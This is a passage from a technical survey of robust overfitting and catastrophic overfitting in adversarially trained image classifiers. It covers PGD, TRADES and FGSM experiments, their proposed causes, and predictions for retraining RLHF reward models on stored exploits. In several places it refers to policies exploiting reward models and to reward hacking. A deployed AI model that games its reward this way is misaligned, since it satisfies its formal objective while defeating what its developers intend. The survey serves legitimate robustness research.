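Other studies found milder effects from repeated epochs. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of how RLHF favours long answers, found no significant drop in accuracy on held-out comparisons after five epochs. Wolf and colleagues trained all their reward models for five epochs. Gao and colleagues compared four epochs over one dataset with a single epoch over four times as much data. The extra epochs did not change the gold score, while the extra data raised it substantially.

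The results may disagree partly because they use different metrics. The loss penalizes confident mistakes, whereas accuracy measures only whether the model scores the preferred response higher. If a reward model becomes overconfident, its validation loss can therefore rise while its rankings stay about as accurate. Datasets and model sizes also differ. But none of the work cited here reports that repeated training on the same data made a reward model more robust, and one epoch remains a sensible default.

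That habit makes the memorization of individual exploits less likely. If a reward model starts from scratch each round and passes over its data once, then even after ten rounds the current model has trained on a first-round exploit only once. If developers instead continue training the old reward model on the accumulated data, it trains on that exploit again each round, and its training becomes more like a classifier's hundred epochs. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) offers a way to make several epochs safer by moving the labels towards the model's own predictions after each epoch, so that rare comparisons change the rewards very little. This is a drawback when retraining on exploits, because a newly found exploit is a rare comparison whose reward should change a lot.

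Short training does not, however, keep a reward model from learning to resist only the exploits it was trained on. A reward model can learn the rule "no punctuation, low score" in a single pass, apply it correctly to every new prompt, and remain as vulnerable as before to random text in the middle of a response. It has not memorized any stored responses and would do well on a test with held-out inputs. Similarly, an image network trained against one-step attacks can fail against PGD because the attacks it trained on were too narrow. In a retraining loop, the corresponding factor is the variety of exploits that the policy or the attacker finds, which neither the number of epochs nor the number of stored pairs measures.

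## Learning curves of adversarially trained image classifiers

In ordinary image classification, developers commonly train large networks for as long as they can, since the error on new images usually keeps falling even after a network has fitted its training set. Rice and colleagues found that doing the same in adversarial training considerably reduces robustness.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Their main network was a Wide ResNet, a convolutional image network, with 28 layers and ten times the basic number of channels per layer. They trained it for 200 epochs against a PGD attack with 10 steps of size 2/255 and the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, and ran the same attack on the test images. The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150.

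Robust test error showed no sign of overfitting for the first 100 epochs. Just after the first drop in the learning rate, it fell to 43.2%, its lowest value in the run. It then rose, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the attack succeeded on about 820 more of them at the end than at the best checkpoint. Robust error on the training images kept falling while test error rose.

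Clean test error fell from 13.9% at the most robust checkpoint to 13.4% at the end of training, so a developer who tracked only unaltered images would have missed the robust overfitting and concluded that the later epochs had helped a little.

### Four datasets

Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (a far larger collection in 1,000 classes), using two kinds of limit on the attacker. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each colour value separately, as in the experiment above. An ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few values a lot or many values a little. In the table, "best" is the lowest robust test error at any checkpoint and "final" is the average over the last five epochs. All figures are percentages.

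| Dataset | Limit on the attack | Best robust error | Final robust error | Rise | Clean error, best checkpoint to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 | 10.2 to 10.0 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 | 7.2 to 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 | 13.9 to 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 | 11.3 to 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 | 47.3 to 45.9 |
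| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 | 37.5 to 39.9 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 | 37.0 to 50.5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, stated inconsistently | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 | 40.1 to 63.2 |

Robust error rises in every row, but some rows are stronger evidence of overfitting than others. The lowest point of a noisy curve lies below its end even without overfitting, so the rise has to be compared with the noise. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, robust error rose by 8.2 points and its standard deviation over the last five epochs was 0.4 points, so noise cannot explain the rise. The SVHN rise under the ℓ2 limit is also larger than its noise (0.3 points), but small.

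The ImageNet rows show the largest rises but deserve the least weight. Rice and colleagues took robust networks that other researchers had released and continued training them. The ℓ∞ network started at a robust error of 66.4%, reached 62.7% at its best checkpoint and ended at 85.5%, with a standard deviation of almost 9 points over the last five epochs. No logs of its earlier training survived, so the curve does not show when robustness would peak in a normal ImageNet run. Clean error also rose steeply, unlike on CIFAR-10, and part of the deterioration may be due to unstable training rather than overfitting. The paper gives the ℓ2 perturbation limit as 76/255, 128/255 and 3 in different places. The value 3 is the most plausible, because the attack it describes takes steps of 0.5, which would reach either of the smaller limits almost immediately.

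Robust overfitting also occurs without PGD training. In training on CIFAR-10 with the one-step fast gradient sign method, using a step small enough to avoid catastrophic overfitting, robust error rose from a low of 53.7% to 59.8% at the end.

### Learning-rate schedules

The CIFAR-10 error began to rise soon after a sudden drop in the learning rate, so Rice and colleagues tested whether the drop might have caused the rise. They trained a smaller network, a ResNet-18, with four gentler schedules. One lowered the rate in nine small steps over 500 epochs, one lowered it linearly between epochs 100 and 150, one followed a cosine curve, and one raised the rate from zero to 0.2 and brought it back to zero. The gentler schedules produced smoother curves, but robust overfitting appeared under all of them. Their best checkpoints also had higher error than the 46.7% that the same network reached with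 sudden drops.

Tuning the sudden drop in learning rate made little difference. Dropping the rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 improved the best checkpoint's robust error to 46.0%. Moving the drop earlier, to between epochs 60 and 90, gave 46.9% to 47.4%, and starting training at a rate of 0.5 gave 51.0%. In every case, robust error rose after the best checkpoint.

Robust overfitting can begin without a drop in the learning rate. The SVHN runs started at 0.01, the rate that the CIFAR-10 runs reached only after their first drop, and robust error on SVHN began to rise before the rate changed. With the ℓ2 limit, this happened after just nine epochs. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, saw the same rise on CIFAR-10 with a constant learning rate. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) reports that a smooth one-cycle schedule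 did not prevent robust overfitting with the usual cross-entropy loss, but relieved it when combined with a squared loss.

But short schedules can hide the problem. Rice and colleagues trained one network with the one-step attack for 50 epochs, using the learning-rate schedule that rises and falls once, and it finished at 53.2%, about as good as the best checkpoint of the 200-epoch run. Robust overfitting returned when they trained for more epochs, and the network had not learned enough when they trained for fewer. A schedule that happens to end at the right moment is a form of early stopping, so a claim that a new schedule prevents robust overfitting should include results from continued training.

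### Network width and double descent

Larger networks and longer training can both make a model fit its training set more closely. In ordinary deep learning, test error often shows double descent as the network grows. It falls, rises around the size at which the network can just fit all its training data, then falls again. If longer training had the same effect as a larger network, robust error should also fall again as training continues.

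Rice and colleagues tested this by varying the width of their Wide ResNet. Increasing the width produced a double descent, with the final robust error falling steadily beyond a width factor of 5. At the standard factor of 10, the best and final robust errors were 43.2% and 51.4%. At a factor of 20, the largest their hardware could run, they were 41.8% and 48.8%. Doubling the width therefore lowered both errors, but the final error was still 7 percentage points above the best, and the wider network at the end of training was less robust than the narrower one at its best checkpoint. They concluded that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena, since greater width improves robustness while longer training reduces it.

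Dong and colleagues dispute this. They kept the learning rate fixed and trained for far more epochs than usual. In a Wide ResNet with a width factor of 5, robust test error fell, rose, and then began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network the error only fell and then rose, and in a small one it fell throughout. They interpret robust overfitting as the early part of a double descent over training time, which the 200-epoch runs were too short to show in full.

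The disagreement matters more for theory than for practice. An epoch with a 10-step attack takes roughly eleven times as much compute as an ordinary one, so few developers will train for 1,000 epochs hoping for a second descent when they already have a good checkpoint at epoch 100. The result for the small network is more useful because it shows that longer training does not harm every network. It also suggests that a network needs enough capacity to fit the attacked training images before it can overfit to them.

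### The published advantage of TRADES

Robust overfitting also distorted comparisons between training methods. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, changes the loss so that developers can trade clean accuracy against robustness. Its reported robust error on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, which looks 8 points better than the 51.4% that plain PGD training reaches by its final epochs.

The published TRADES robust error of 43.4% came from an early checkpoint. The TRADES paper describes 100 epochs with learning-rate drops at epochs 75 and 90, but the released code stopped at epoch 76, one epoch after the first drop. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES themselves, its best checkpoint had a robust error of 44.1%, and the error rose to 50.6% by the end of a full-length run. They then applied early stopping to plain PGD training as well. With the same architecture and the attack that Zhang and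 colleagues had used for evaluation, its best checkpoint had a robust error of 42.3%, slightly better than the published TRADES figure. Under Rice and colleagues' own, somewhat stronger attack, the best checkpoints had robust errors of 43.2% for plain PGD training and 45.0% for TRADES.

So the apparent advance came from stopping training at a different point. Rice and colleagues concluded the same about virtually all the gains reported for newer algorithms over plain PGD training, and urged researchers to choose checkpoints on validation data and to look at whole learning curves. Their comparison selects the best checkpoints on the test set, which inflates both methods' results. The bias is probably small, because on the ResNet-18 a checkpoint chosen with 1,000 held-out training images came within 0.2 points of the best one.

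Robust accuracy has improved since then. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) lists CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks that needs no tuning for each network. Early-stopped PGD training has a robust accuracy of 53.4%. The best later method listed without extra images, which also used a larger network, has 57.1%, and the paper's own method, which adds millions of generated images, has 70.7%.

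### Replications with stronger attacks and more images

Late checkpoints are more vulnerable to AutoAttack as well as to PGD. Dong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with PGD and tested it with AutoAttack. Between the best and last checkpoints, robust accuracy fell from 47.4% to 41.4% on CIFAR-10, from 24.8% to 19.8% on CIFAR-100, and from 17.2% to 15.4% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The curve has been easy to reproduce. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) begins with a new example, in which robust test accuracy peaks partway through training and then declines while robust training accuracy keeps rising.

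Adding training images can reduce or eliminate the late drop in robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained Wide ResNets for 400 epochs with the TRADES loss and added different numbers of CIFAR-10-like images from a generative model. With no added images, accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 54.4% around epoch 91 and ended at 45.3%. This 9.1-point drop shrank to 6.9 points with 50,000 added images, 5.4 with 100,000 and 0.8 with 200,000, and disappeared with 500,000. With 20 million generated images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised final accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3%. Without generated images, training for 800 epochs gave a slightly worse result than training for 400.

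In all these runs, an epoch was 50,000 training images. In the 400-epoch runs that compared different numbers of added images, originals made up 30% of each epoch, so the network saw each original about 120 times. In the run without generated images, robustness peaked when the network had seen each original only 91 times. Repeating the originals more often than that was evidently harmless as long as enough other images were mixed in, so the number of repetitions alone cannot explain robust overfitting.

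### The size of the perturbation

Nearly all the CIFAR-10 results so far use a limit of 8/255. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, trained the same ResNet-18 with limits of 0 (ordinary training), 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, in units of 1/255, and tested each network at its own limit. They saw no robust overfitting at small limits and strong robust overfitting at large ones. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, compared limits of 2, 4, 6 and 8 and found the same pattern, with weak robust overfitting at 2/255 and strong robust overfitting at 8/255.

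The trend seems to reverse at perturbation limits above 8/255. Wei and colleagues report that robust accuracy fell from 47.8% at the best checkpoint to 42.5% at the last with a limit of 8/255, from 38.7% to 34.1% with 12/255, and from 31.3% to 28.1% with 16/255. The drop shrinks in percentage points, which they describe as a decline in robust overfitting. But each network lost between 10% and 12% of its best robust accuracy, so much of the apparent improvement may be because the networks trained with larger limits had less accuracy to lose.

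The severity of overfitting at a given perturbation limit also depends on the task. The ImageNet network deteriorated badly at a limit of only 4/255, although there are doubts about that run, so 4/255 is not a mild setting for every task. Exploits of a reward model have no size limit, so the perturbation experiments cannot be used to predict whether a retrained reward model would overfit mildly or severely.

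### New images, new classes and new kinds of attack

All the curves above were measured on held-out images, so a rise in robust error means the network has become less robust on new images to attacks within the training limit. The AutoAttack results show that this loss also occurs when the attack searches within that limit in other ways. None of these experiments included a different kind of attack, such as rotating the image or covering part of it with a patch, so the curves don't show whether a network well past its best checkpoint would be worse against such attacks, no different, or better.

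A flat curve can also mislead, because it may not hold for classes left out of training. In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) used CLIP, a model that classifies an image by matching it to short texts. They kept the model fixed and trained only a short prompt against PGD with a limit of 4/255. The loss under attack stayed stable on new images from the training classes, but it rose on images from other classes as training went on. The gap between that rising loss and the loss on clean images of the same classes also widened.

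Chen and colleagues treat this as distinct from robust overfitting, which appears on new images of the same classes. They suspect that the prompt had learned to undo the perturbation patterns that the attack produces on the training classes. A developer who tested only on the training classes would have seen no problem in the learning curve and kept training.

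## Theory and experiments on the cause of robust overfitting

Researchers have proposed at least seven explanations for robust overfitting, and several of them can be true together. Some concern the training data, some describe how the network changes late in training, and one concerns the event that starts the overfitting. The best-supported explanation is that once a network has learned the general patterns it can use, it lowers its training loss further by memorizing hard images. Training with labels that assign 100% probability to one class encourages this memorization, and experiments that softened those labels nearly eliminated robust overfitting. The evidence for most of the other explanations is correlational or can be interpreted in more than one way.

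### Too little data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues trained a network that fitted the attacked CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly but got only 47% of attacked test images right. They reported this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), two years before Rice and colleagues named robust overfitting. The paper also proves that robust learning can need more data than ordinary learning, even in a very simple problem.

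Their Gaussian model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. An example consists of d numbers:

x = yθ + σ · noise

The vector θ has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size, and the noise is an independent standard normal number for each entry. The learner does not know θ. The noise level σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4), so when d is large the noise in a single entry swamps the signal and the learner has to combine evidence from many entries. An attacker may change each entry by at most ε. Schmidt and colleagues proved three results, in which c and c′ are constants:

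- For ordinary learning, one example is enough. The classifier w = yx, which labels a new input by the sign of w·x, has an error of at most 1% with high probability.
- For robust learning, averaging yx over n examples gives a robust error of at most 1% if n ≥ cε²√d. This holds for ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4.
- No learning method of any kind does much better. With σ at the top of its range and n ≤ c′ε²√d / log d, the expected robust error is close to one half, which is no better than guessing.

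As d grows, robust learning therefore needs roughly √d times as much data as ordinary learning.

Suppose d is 100 million, so that d^(1/4) is 100, and let σ be 50, ε be 0.25 and every entry of θ be +1 or −1. After one example, each weight in w is ±1 plus noise of size 50. Divided by d, the score of a new example averages 1 in favour of the correct class, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The classifier makes a mistake only if the score falls at least four standard deviations below its average, which happens about three times in 100,000. But an attacker can lower the score by ε times the average size of a weight, as in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues. That average size is about 40, so the attack subtracts 10 from a score that averages 1 and practically always succeeds.

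Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. With 100 examples the average weight is 4.07 and the attack subtracts 1.02, still slightly more than the signal. With 120 examples it subtracts 0.93, and the robust error drops below 1%. So averaging needs about 120 examples for robust classification but only one for ordinary classification.

A better method could need fewer than 120 examples, but it would need at least five. With four, the exact form of the lower bound gives an expected robust error of at least 48%. The error is this high because the learner's best estimate of θ is still so close to zero that the attacker can usually subtract all of it from an input without changing any entry by more than 0.25. The altered input then gives the learner no information about the class.

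The model explains why robustness can require more data, but it doesn't predict how much is required on CIFAR-10. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the same calculation gives only three examples instead of one. The amount required also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every entry is +1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each entry to the nearer of these values undoes any attack with ε below 1, so one example is enough again. Schmidt and colleagues found that a similar rounding step greatly reduced the data needed on MNIST, whose images are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

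Experiments on larger datasets support the data explanation. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy stopped improving at far fewer images than robust accuracy did. The late drop in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also disappeared when Wang and colleagues added 500,000 generated images.

But the theorem does not include training time. It can explain a gap between training and test accuracy, but a shortage of data cannot by itself explain why a run's last checkpoint is worse than its best, since both were trained on the same 50,000 images. Something must happen late in training that more data would prevent. In recent theory, too, a close fit to the training set is not always harmful. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which overfitting does little damage to robust test error when the number of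 examples times the squared signal-to-noise ratio is large enough and the attack is small compared with the signal.

### Memorized labels

Two papers from 2021 attribute robust overfitting to the labels. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) first tested whether a network can memorize attacked images. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, which left no rule to learn. With the TRADES loss, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on the attacked training images. Plain PGD training failed to converge because its gradients were unstable, but it also fitted the random labels when training began with clean images and gradually gave more weight to attacked ones. The network therefore had enough capacity to memorize the attacked images.

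They argued that, with true labels, the problem is that a standard label puts 100% of the probability on one class. Some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, and a well-calibrated classifier would be unsure about them after an attack. The loss still rewards more certainty, and late in training the network becomes more certain by memorizing those images. Two networks that started from different random parameters largely agreed on which training images were hard (a rank correlation of 0.85), so hardness is not specific to one run.

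Their stronger evidence comes from changing the training target. They penalized the network for departing from a running average of its own earlier predictions on each image, which discourages it from suddenly becoming confident late in training. On a ResNet-18, this reduced the gap between best and final robust accuracy from 7.7 to 1.0 points under PGD and from 5.9 to 1.0 under AutoAttack.

In the other paper, Chengyu Dong and colleagues argue that the attack itself creates label noise. An attacked image of a cat may be somewhat more ambiguous than the original, but training copies the original label unchanged. They prove a lower bound on the resulting share of wrong labels:

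share ≥ (ε/2)(1 − q)(a/L) − (ε²/4)b − sampling error

Here q is the average probability that a clean training image truly belongs to its labelled class, L limits how fast that probability changes with the image, and a and b are the smallest and largest curvature of the probability near the image. For small ε, the bound rises with attack size and falls as the images become clearer. If attacks move 10% of the true probability away from every label, the effect is like having at least 10% of labels wrong, because every image contributes. The proof relies on the strong assumption that a is positive all around each image.

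One of their experiments resembles the retraining of reward models on stored exploits. They used an already robust network to attack 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then trained a new network on the stored results with standard training. With large perturbations, such as 16/255, test error rose markedly during training. It did not rise when they trained on clean images, or on images with random Gaussian noise of up to 80/255. Stored attacks can therefore cause overfitting even when no new attacks are generated during training, and corrupting the images is not enough to cause it.

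They then replaced the labels with a mix of the original labels and the softened predictions of an earlier robust network. The late drop in accuracy under AutoAttack shrank from 5.9 to 0.25 points on CIFAR-10 and from 5.0 to 0.1 points on CIFAR-100.

Label noise can also explain why clean error hardly moves during robust overfitting. In a simple digit-classification task, *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) found that error under a PGD attack rose sharply as the share of wrong training labels grew, while clean error rose much more slowly. A memorized wrong label affects only a small region around its image, so few new images fall inside that region, but an attacker can push many into it.

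A theorem by More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, gives partial support. They consider a predictor trained with squared loss on labels with unavoidable noise s². If its clean training loss is r, its output changes by at most L per unit of distance and the attack has size ρ, then

robust test loss − robust training loss ≥ s² − (√r + Lρ)²

No predictor can have an expected loss below s² on new data, so a predictor with a training loss below s² has fitted noise. For example, with s² = 0.04, r = 0.01 and Lρ = 0.05, the gap is at least 0.0175. The bound shows that fitting noise creates a gap. However, for a given r and L it is largest when ρ is zero, so it does not explain why adversarial training overfits more than ordinary training.

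The label-noise explanation also fits the effect of the perturbation limit only up to 8/255. Above that limit, robust overfitting did not grow further, although larger perturbations should distort the labels more.

### Images that a network cannot learn robustly

Lee and Chung identified the training images that they think cause robust overfitting. They trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and took the most robust checkpoint from each run. All 60 ResNet-18 networks misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The number was 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2 and 1,559 for a large Wide ResNet. Since larger networks classify many of these images correctly, most of the images are probably labeled correctly but too hard for a particular architecture to learn robustly.

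A theoretical model shows how a few unlearnable images could cause robust overfitting. Each image in the model contains one useful feature and a lot of random noise, and an image is unlearnable if the network cannot represent its feature. Adversarial training first learns the feature in the ordinary images, which then have low loss and barely change the parameters. The unlearnable images still have high loss, and the network can reduce it only by memorizing their noise. An attacker can then exploit the memorized noise on new images. Robust test error ends up near one half, whereas it approaches zero if the training set contains no unlearnable images.

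On CIFAR-10, Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable images with unlearnable ones, and robust overfitting worsened as the share grew. They also trained networks on the predicted probabilities of a robust "teacher" network. Across five such methods, the late drop averaged 7.2 points with a teacher that was confident about the unlearnable images and 0.5 points with one that was unsure about them. The confident teacher was also robust, so the teacher's robustness alone does not explain the smaller drop.

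This is the most complete account of how memorization causes the decline, but the theory assumes the crucial step, that the network cannot represent the feature in the hard images. Small networks have the most unlearnable images, yet the small network in Chengyu Dong and colleagues' long runs did not overfit. Robust overfitting would then need both unlearnable images and spare capacity. A larger network has fewer unlearnable images but more spare capacity, and the theory does not determine which effect is larger.

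### Examples whose loss is already small

Yu and colleagues removed data during training and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. A ResNet-18 still overfitted when they removed attacked images with large loss from epoch 100 onwards, but robust overfitting disappeared when they removed those with small loss from the start of training. They concluded that robust overfitting comes from attacked images that have become too easy for the network, mainly those whose loss became small only after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100.

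This finding is partly compatible with memorization. A hard image has a large loss before the network memorizes it and a small loss afterwards, so images that become easy late in training could be the memorized ones. The result of removing large-loss images at epoch 100 is harder to reconcile with memorization, because this should have removed many hard images before the network could memorize them. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues obtained a conflicting result by training two networks, each on examples that the other had filtered to exclude noisy labels. This method reduced the late drop in robust accuracy under PGD from 7.7 to 0.8 points, although its best robust accuracy was lower than with plain PGD training.

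Removing small-loss images also does little to distinguish between explanations of robust overfitting. It stops training on each image once the network fits it well, which amounts to early stopping applied to each image separately. Almost any explanation predicts that this will help.

Yu and colleagues then kept all the images but tried to prevent their loss from falling below a minimum, 1.5 for CIFAR-10. An image has that loss when the network gives its correct class a probability of only 22%, so the method, like softer labels, keeps the network from becoming certain. One version multiplied small losses up to the minimum. It reduced the late drop in accuracy under PGD from 7.9 points to almost nothing, but this was misleading, because its best accuracy under AutoAttack was 28%, compared with 48% for plain PGD training. A second version perturbed the network's parameters to raise the small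 losses. It reduced the late drop under both attacks and raised the best AutoAttack accuracy to 51%.

*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) combined this second version with the running-average penalty of Yinpeng Dong and colleagues. The combination behaved much like parameter perturbation alone and was no more robust. With parameter perturbation, the average probability of the correct class on training images was still about 0.4 at epoch 200. The two methods probably overlap because both limit overconfidence, although one could have dominated the other.

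### Sharp minima

Another explanation concerns the shape of the loss as a function of the network's parameters. Training ends near a minimum of the robust training loss, and small changes to the parameters raise the loss much more if that minimum is sharp than if it is flat. The loss on new images has its minimum at slightly different parameters, so a network in a sharp minimum of the training loss may have a much higher loss on new images.

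Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that flatness decreased significantly during robust overfitting, so early stopping in effect selects a flatter minimum. Training methods that produced more robust networks also reached flatter minima. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues compared four measures that might predict the gap between robust training and test accuracy, using networks trained on true and random labels. Flatness of the loss with respect to the parameters was a more reliable measure than the other three, which were two measures of weight size and one of the loss's curvature with respect to the input image.

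The link between sharp minima and robust overfitting is a correlation, and memorization could itself produce a sharp minimum. Perturbing the parameters during training reduces robust overfitting, but this does not favour sharpness over overconfidence as the cause, because Yu and colleagues used the same operation to raise small losses. Stutz and colleagues found that deliberately adding label noise goes with flatter minima and better robustness, which is hard to reconcile with a simple label-noise explanation. However, random noise that changes during training is hard to memorize, so it may discourage certainty, whereas fixed noise rewards memorization.

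### The balance between network and attacker

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) treats adversarial training as a game between an attacker and a trainer that updates the network. At a high learning rate, the two are in balance and robustness stays roughly constant. When the learning rate drops, the trainer can fit the training images more finely, but the attacker gets no stronger. The network then memorizes non-robust features, patterns that help predict the class but are easy for an attack to change. Memorizing them lowers the training loss but doesn't make the network more robust on new images. Three ways of restoring the balance greatly reduced robust overfitting.

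This explains why the decline so often begins just after a drop in the learning rate, but the drop isn't necessary, because robust overfitting also occurs at a constant learning rate. The evidence is still consistent with a weaker claim, that the decline begins when the network's ability to fit the images outgrows the strength of the attack, whatever the cause. This claim is difficult to test without an independent measure of the balance between the two. The perturbation limit can't serve as that measure, because raising it strengthens the attack but, up to 8/255, makes robust overfitting worse.

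### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues propose that the network stops using some useful features late in training. Wheels, for example, are evidence for both "automobile" and "truck" and help rule out the other eight classes. But in a photograph of a car they also raise the score for "truck", which increases the loss under the standard label. Once the loss is fairly low, the network can reduce it further by relying on features that belong to only one class.

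To measure this, Wei and colleagues computed how much each feature in the network's last layer contributes to a class's score on attacked test images. They averaged these contributions for each class, computed the cosine similarity between every pair of classes, and added up the positive similarities. The total was 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint of a CIFAR-10 run and 9.0 at the last. After catastrophic overfitting in one-step training, it was 2.1. When they trained on a teacher's softer predictions, which might give "truck" some probability for a picture of a car, the total changed little between the best and last checkpoints.

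They also analysed a linear classifier for three classes. Above a certain perturbation size, minimizing the robust loss sets the weight on shared features to zero, although some weight on them would make the classifier more robust. Softer labels raise that threshold. But the analysis averages over the entire data distribution, which amounts to training with unlimited data. This classifier stops using shared features because minimizing the robust loss doesn't maximize robust accuracy, and more data would not help. In practice, more images did remove the late drop, so the disappearance of shared features may be a sign of memorization or overconfidence. Showing that it is a cause would require an experiment that preserves these features without softening the labels or adding data.

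### An attack that maximizes the wrong quantity

PGD usually searches for the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy loss, the standard training loss for classifiers. Robust error counts misclassifications, and the perturbation with the highest loss may not cause one even when another perturbation does. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two other classes 0.30 each, so the classification is still correct and the loss is 0.92. Another gives the correct class 0.45 and a single wrong class 0.55, which causes a misclassification with a loss of 0.80. An attacker that maximizes the loss would choose the first perturbation and miss the error.

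*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) argues that this mismatch removes any guarantee of robustness. A low cross-entropy loss implies few errors, so the network can reduce errors by minimizing it, but an attacker that raises the loss won't necessarily find errors. The paper therefore gives the attacker and the network different objectives. Its attack, BETA, tries to raise each wrong class's score above the correct class's and keeps the most successful attempt. The network still minimizes cross-entropy on the resulting adversarial examples.

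In the paper's experiments, training with BETA eliminated robust overfitting, and the final networks performed about as well as early-stopped networks from ordinary adversarial training. BETA is also a strong attack. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, ran it for 30 steps from a single start, while AutoAttack used four attacks with 100 steps and five restarts. The non-zero-sum paper reports almost identical robustness estimates from the two.

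The result shows that changing the attacker's objective can prevent robust overfitting, but not that the mismatch is the usual cause, because softer labels and additional images also prevent most of the decline without changing that objective. BETA may work by giving the network attacked images that stay hard for longer, which would fit the small-loss and balance explanations equally well.

### Predictions for a reward model

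Suppose developers retrain a reward model on a thousand exploits of one kind, such as responses without punctuation, each paired with a good response. The predictions below are inferred from the image research, not from experiments on reward models.

| Explanation | Inferred prediction for the reward model |
|---|---|
| Too little data | It handles new unpunctuated responses but not other exploits. A thousand varied exploits help more than another thousand of the same kind. |
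| Memorized labels | Correct labels cause little harm, because one simple rule fits them. Harm grows with the number of mislabelled pairs and of passes over them. |
| Unlearnable examples | Harm comes from pairs whose difference in quality the reward model cannot recognize, such as a subtle factual error. A larger reward model has fewer of these. |
| Small loss | The exploits soon become easy, and further training on them does harm even if every label is correct. |
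| Sharp minima | As it overfits, small changes to its parameters alter its rankings more. |
| Imbalance | Stored exploits are an attacker that never adapts, so overfitting starts early. New attacks on the current reward model delay it. |
| Loss of shared features | Little or no effect, because the training loss depends only on the difference between two scores. |
| Mismatched attack objective | Exploits that outscore a good response are more useful for training than those chosen only for a high score. |

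The prediction about shared features differs from the image case because reward models use the Bradley-Terry loss. A feature that two responses share to the same degree adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out, so the loss does not push the reward model to discard it. An image classifier's loss can push it to discard a shared feature such as wheels, because wheels also raise the score of a wrong class.

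An experiment could distinguish between the memorization and small-loss explanations, because they predict opposite results for a clean, uniform training set. Developers could train one reward model on correctly labelled exploits and another on the same exploits with some labels reversed, and continue well past the point where the loss on the correct pairs is close to zero. If only the second model becomes easier to exploit, the reversed labels are the cause. If both do, continued training on easy pairs is enough to cause the problem.

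## Classifiers tested on attacks absent from their training

A retrained reward model may handle familiar exploits, even on new prompts, and still fail against new kinds of exploit. Similarly, an image classifier trained against a narrow attack may learn to resist only that attack. Experiments on this failure are more relevant to reward models than experiments on robust overfitting are, because the classifier overfits to the attack rather than to the training images.

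### Catastrophic overfitting

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) tried to speed up adversarial training by replacing PGD with the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, then attacked it with 50 PGD steps from ten random starts. After plain FGSM training, the network correctly classified 85.2% of clean images and 0.00% of attacked ones. When each training attack started from a random point and took a slightly larger step, the network correctly classified 46.1% of attacked images. PGD training raised this to 50.7% but took 69 minutes, compared with 12 for FGSM.

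Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting because robustness disappears so quickly. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) recorded one such collapse around epoch 23. Accuracy on test images fell from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD but rose from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM, the attack used in training. A developer who monitored only FGSM accuracy would have seen a large improvement.

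The cause is FGSM's single step, which relies on the gradient at the clean image. The step finds the worst perturbation if the loss is linear within the perturbation limit. But if the loss rises until the perturbation reaches half the limit, then falls back to its starting value, FGSM jumps to the limit and finds no increase, while PGD takes smaller steps and finds the peak. Wong and colleagues saw signs of this in collapsed networks, where PGD's perturbations tended to lie inside the permitted range instead of at its edge.

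A network can therefore achieve a low loss under FGSM in two ways. It can become robust, or it can bend its loss around each image so that

loss at the FGSM perturbation ≪ highest loss within the limit

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues called the second outcome a degenerate minimum. They compared it to reward hacking, in which an agent maximizes its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

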